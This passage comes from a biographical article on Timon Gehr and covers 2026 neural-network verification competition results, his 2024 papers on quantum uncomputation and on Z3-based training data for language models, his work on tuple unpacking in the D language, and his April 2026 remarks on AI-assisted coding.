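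α,β-CROWN won, and it also had the highest score in VNN-COMP (2021). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 statements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It builds on CROWN, another group's 2018 method, which is as precise as DeepPoly. When its bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases. In the ReLU example, it would treat x from −1 to 0 and x from 0 to 1 separately, and its bounds on ReLU would be exact in each case. Every split can double the number of cases, so the tool processes many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

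Vibecheck came a close second. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. It uses abstract interpretation on zonotopes, the approach AI2 introduced to the field. Bright, which came seventh, uses DeepPoly's method among others.

Results for α,β-CROWN on six of the 2026 benchmarks show what the best tools can handle:

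| Networks | Parameters | What the tool must prove | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | turn advice meets set conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | reworded sentences keep their label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | label survives small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
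| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained for certification | not stated | label survives small pixel changes | 38 of 60 |

A network's number of parameters, or adjustable weights, is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. The vision transformers are tiny compared with VGG-16, but their operations are harder to bound. The designers had also removed the easy cases from the vision transformer benchmark and the 200-class benchmark.

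Certified networks remain much less accurate than ordinary ones. For the benchmark in the last row, Kaulen trained classifiers with a current method and tested each on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, the best network labelled 83.5% of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. At 8/255 the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% on the original images.

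A verifier can also have bugs, so a sound method does not guarantee a correct answer. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. ACT, which placed tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool. That might be a real advance, but the benchmark contains few if any false statements that would expose a mistaken proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

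Industry has begun to adopt these tools. MATLAB, a widely used engineering package, has supported α,β-CROWN since its first 2026 release. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) demonstrates the tool on the collision-avoidance networks.

### Are small pixel changes too narrow?

A common objection to this work is that resistance to small pixel changes is only a small part of safety. A certified classifier can still mislabel the original image, or fail in fog or on an object it has never seen. Each proof also covers only images close to a given one. A NIPS reviewer of the DeepZ paper, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), raised a related doubt, finding it "not so clear which adversarial attacks are prevented this way".

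Gehr and colleagues had already replied to part of this in 2018, when they noted that AI2 works for any set of inputs that zonotopes can enclose closely, and for safety properties other than a stable label. Later work supports them. The 2026 benchmarks include the stability of controllers, limits on power grids and the remaining life of aircraft parts. Another benchmark covers images that a generative model has sheared, as an example of a change that might occur in the real world. Six tools settled all 72 of its problems.

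Verification can also show that a network is unsafe. On the sentence benchmark, which includes questions about whether a chatbot is human, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 statements.

The reply is convincing about the method, but someone still has to describe the relevant inputs mathematically, and these descriptions can be far from what people care about. One benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre. The sentence benchmark converts each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around them. The box may contain points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type. The box can also miss rewordings that the benchmark's designers did not generate. Scale is a further problem for large language models, which have billions of parameters,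 while the largest network in the competition has 138 million.

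## Research since the doctorate and recorded remarks on AI

After his work on certifying neural networks, Gehr published two papers in 2024. One presents a solution to a problem that Silq had left open, and the other describes training language models to use a constraint solver. Outside ETH, he helped design a new feature for the D programming language. His few public remarks about AI come from discussions among D's developers.

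### The problem that Silq left open

Silq's type checker ensures that a program can safely discard a temporary quantum value, but it does not generate the operations that clean the value up. Silq's designers had proved only that such operations exist. *Modular Synthesis of Efficient Quantum Uncomputation* (Venev, Gehr and colleagues, 2024) gave the first working method for generating them from Silq programs. Two of its four authors, Hristo Venev and Dimitar Dimitrov, work at INSAIT in Sofia.

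The basic tool is the adjoint, the exact reverse of a piece of code. A compiler reverses "A, then B" by reversing B and then A. Q# and several other quantum languages can already generate adjoints, and running the adjoint of a calculation uncomputes its result. Uncomputing this way can take an enormous number of steps in a recursive procedure, one that calls itself.

Suppose a program applies a function f ten times in a row and needs only the final result. A recursive version calls itself to get the result of nine rounds, stores that in a temporary value, and applies f once more. To uncompute the temporary value, it runs the nine-round procedure backwards. But that procedure has already uncomputed its own eight-round value, so the backward run has to compute and uncompute that value again. This repeats at every level below. For n rounds, the program runs f 2ⁿ⁻¹ times and its adjoint 2ⁿ⁻¹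 − 1 times, or 512 and 511 times for ten rounds.

The remedy, which goes back to Charles Bennett's 1973 work on reversible computing, is to keep every intermediate result until the program has the final one, and then uncompute the intermediate results from last to first. Ten rounds then take ten runs of f and nine of its adjoint, but the intermediate results occupy qubits until they are uncomputed.

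### Why methods for circuits fail on recursive programs

Unqomp, a 2021 system that Vechev also co-authored, adds efficient uncomputation automatically, but only to a quantum circuit, which is a fixed sequence of basic operations called gates. A recursive program describes a different circuit for each number of rounds. To use Unqomp on such a program, a programmer has to choose the number of rounds, write out every call in full and process the resulting circuit, which is workable for the example above.

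Unqomp breaks down when a procedure calls its own adjoint, as Silq allows. The compiler then needs a circuit for the adjoint to work out the uncomputation, but the adjoint itself depends on that uncomputation. The programmer can reverse the circuit as it stands before uncomputation, but that circuit leaves temporary values behind, so its reverse needs those values as input. Reversing the finished circuit instead gives correct results, but that circuit already includes the uncomputation, so the number of gates roughly doubles with each level of recursion.

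Venev and colleagues avoid this circle by generating the uncomputation before they turn the program into a circuit. They translate Silq into an intermediate language that still has functions, recursion and adjoints and, like Silq, tracks which operations are `qfree`. Their algorithm goes backwards through each function and replaces every instruction to forget a value with the steps that uncompute it. They can then generate the adjoint by reversing the order of the instructions.

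The algorithm also makes a second version of each function that puts its temporary values in a "garbage bin" instead of uncomputing them. Wherever a program computes something it will later uncompute, it calls this second version. The matching backward call takes the values out of the bin, so the program never has to recompute them.

One of the paper's examples computes the majority of three bits a, b and c. The program first sets a temporary bit x to 1 if a and b differ and to 0 if they agree. The majority is b if they agree and c if they differ, since a and b then cancel out. The program still has a and b at the end, so it can use them to reset x.

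The team proved that the algorithm correctly uncomputes a forgotten value if a `qfree` operation created it and that operation's inputs are still available or can be recovered in the same way. They also showed that the finished program makes at most twice as many function calls as the original, even if forgetting a value in the original takes no work. That guarantee covers running time but not the number of qubits.

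These conditions exclude some safe cases. If a program computes y from x with a function that never gives two inputs the same output, y determines x, so the program could in principle forget x. That requires computing x from y, which can be very hard, and the algorithm does not attempt it.

### Results against Unqomp

Venev and colleagues tested two recursive programs like the ones above on registers of ten qubits. The table gives the number of gates in the resulting circuits:

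| Recursion depth | No adjoint calls: Unqomp | No adjoint calls: new method | Adjoint calls: Unqomp | Adjoint calls: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 92 | 136 | 92 |
| 5 | 472 | 276 | 2,656 | 284 |
| 10 | 892 | 504 | 85,984 | 522 |

The last row shows the exponential growth clearly, but the saving there isn't typical. The team picked an example in which the effect would be large, and they had to invert Unqomp's circuits by hand because Unqomp cannot invert them.

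They also compared the systems on eleven standard quantum algorithms, each in a small and a large version. The new method used fewer two-qubit gates in every case, which matters because these are particularly hard to build in hardware. It often used more single-qubit gates but never needed more than one extra qubit. With standard circuit optimisations, the large version of Grover's algorithm took 5,680 gates instead of 8,202, and an addition circuit took 2,765 instead of 4,560. Unqomp had the lower total for only one algorithm, a rotation defined by a polynomial. The large version took 77,547 gates with Unqomp and 94,485 with the new method, though the new method needed 11 qubits and Unqomp needed 19.

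The new compiler achieves these reductions partly through better uncomputation and partly by simplifying programs, for instance by working out calculations on known constants in advance. The simplification probably explains the largest proportional reduction, in which Shor's algorithm factored 15 with 80 gates instead of 5,705. Factoring 55 took 21,619 gates instead of 76,560.

The compiler covers a large part of Silq but does not remove the limits of its type system. Hirata and Heunen give two functions, `forget` and `reinitialize`, that programmers can define in Qurts but not in Silq. Lewis and Gehr had discussed this problem in 2021.

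### Training language models to use a solver

The second 2024 paper appeared at a workshop on mathematical reasoning at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Language models often make mistakes in long calculations, so developers train them to hand such work to ordinary software. This works for popular tools, which appear often in the code that models learn from, but specialised tools have too little training material. In *Constraint-Based Synthetic Data Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, Fedoseev, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) found that the tools in common use were also inadequate for counting problems.

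They turned to Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver takes a list of conditions, which can include arithmetic, and looks for values that meet all of them. For example, a model can write a short program to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 but not by 5. The program uses Z3 to find a number that meets these conditions, excludes it, and repeats until none are left, which gives a count of 27. The model has to state the problem correctly, but the program does the counting with Z3.

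Fedoseev and colleagues generated the missing training material themselves. They used the grammar of SMT, which defines what counts as a valid condition, to produce problems with solutions in Python code that calls Z3. Language models they trained further on this data became substantially better at writing correct conditions for Z3, and better at solving mathematical problems overall. Models have improved greatly at mathematics since 2024, so current ones may gain less from such training.

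This is Gehr's only paper on language models. His only known later paper is the 2025 one on qblaze.

### Work on the D programming language

Gehr has used D throughout his research. He and his colleagues wrote AI2, PSI and Silq in it. PSI's parser, the part that reads a program's text, began as a parser for D itself, according to *PSI Solver*. The D community already knew Gehr when Silq came out. When a user posted a link to Silq on D's mailing list in July 2020, Schveighoffer (2020) replied in *Silq is a programming language for quantum computing...written in D* that one of the authors looked familiar.

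Gehr also takes part in the D Language Foundation's monthly meetings, where about a dozen developers discuss changes to the language. Mike Parker, who writes up the meetings, lists Gehr among the attendees in *D Language Foundation June 2025 Monthly Meeting Summary* (2025) and *D Language Foundation April 2026 Monthly Meeting Summary* (2026).

In an April 2026 discussion there, for example, D's developers wanted a way to mark functions that run only during compilation, so that the compiler would not generate machine code for them. Walter Bright, who created D, suggested using an existing feature instead. Gehr pointed out that a function called in this way would still end up in the compiled program. Bright replied that the linker, which assembles the final program, strips out unused functions. Gehr answered that the compiler would still spend time generating them. Bright eventually agreed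 to a new marker by Rikki Cattermole, and it became part of the compiler in May.

His largest documented contribution to D's design concerns tuples, small groups of values that can have different types. A D function can return a status code and a message together as a tuple, but the programmer then has to store the tuple and take out each part by its position, with `res[0]` and `res[1]`. If someone later swaps the order, the program may use the wrong value. The new feature, called unpacking, does it in one line:

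`auto (status, message) = getResult();`

In May 2025 a forum user called Meta put forward a tuple proposal based on a broader one that Gehr had written, along with an implementation, some years earlier. In *Tuple Unpacking Syntax*, Meta credited Gehr and Nick Treleaven with most of the design and programming. Treleaven replied that the hard work was all Gehr's. OpenD, a separate version of the D language, had shipped the feature months earlier with Gehr's help.

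In the discussion that followed, Gehr argued for unambiguous syntax. One user wanted to write `int (a, b) = tuple(1, 2)` when both values are whole numbers. Gehr objected that the compiler could also read such a line as assigning to an existing object. He also preferred a way of unpacking lists that lets the compiler catch a list of the wrong length over a simpler version that would fail only when the program runs.

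Bright and Átila Neves approved the proposal in November 2025 as DIP 1053. In *DIP 1053, "Tuple Unpacking Syntax", Accepted* (2025), Parker thanks Jared Hanson, Treleaven and Gehr for putting it together. According to The D Blog, unpacking also works for nested tuples, in loops and in the parameters of unnamed functions, but not yet in the parameters of ordinary functions.

Some users thought the result was unfinished because D still has no built-in tuple type. Gehr (2026), in *The D Blog is Back*, called unpacking "a pretty canonical and uncontroversial half" of the larger plan. He wrote that large proposals tend to stall when people disagree over details or refuse to accept part of an unfinished project. The feature had been approved but was not yet in D's main compiler. In the same post, dated 13 April 2026, Gehr wrote that he still had to submit the code and that he thought a remaining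 bug had caused the delay.

### Remarks on AI

Gehr's known public remarks on AI all date from April 2026 and are about using it to write software. None are about AI risk, alignment or regulation.

On 7 April, D users argued on the mailing list about a bug fix that one of them considered bad, poorly reviewed and merged too early. The fix's author replied that it restored the compiler's earlier behaviour and asked what was wrong with it. In *Another example of how AI is bad, bug fix for 20875*, Gehr (2026) answered that people were reacting this way because the author had credited a language model as co-author. He did not say whether he thought the credit or the reaction was justified.

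Ten days later, the foundation discussed AI at its monthly meeting. Dennis Korpel had found Claude Code very capable for some tasks and asked how much AI-written code the others would accept. Bright wanted changes small enough to review. Neves, who was enthusiastic about AI agents, trusted thorough tests. Mathias Lang said that whoever submits code is responsible for it.

Gehr had seen people recommend letting the AI do the work and then debugging the result, but according to Parker's summary, he found that the reverse worked better. Gehr presumably meant writing the code himself and having the AI look for bugs, though Parker doesn't spell this out.

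He also described asking Claude to get exceptions working in WebAssembly, a format that lets compiled programs run in web browsers. Exceptions let a program stop what it is doing when something goes wrong and jump to code that deals with the problem. Claude did it in about eight hours. The result seemed to work for what Gehr needed, but he had no idea what it might have broken.

In a discussion about running AI models on one's own computer, Gehr said that professional graphics cards with faster memory suit some applications better than consumer cards, but cost more than most people can comfortably afford.
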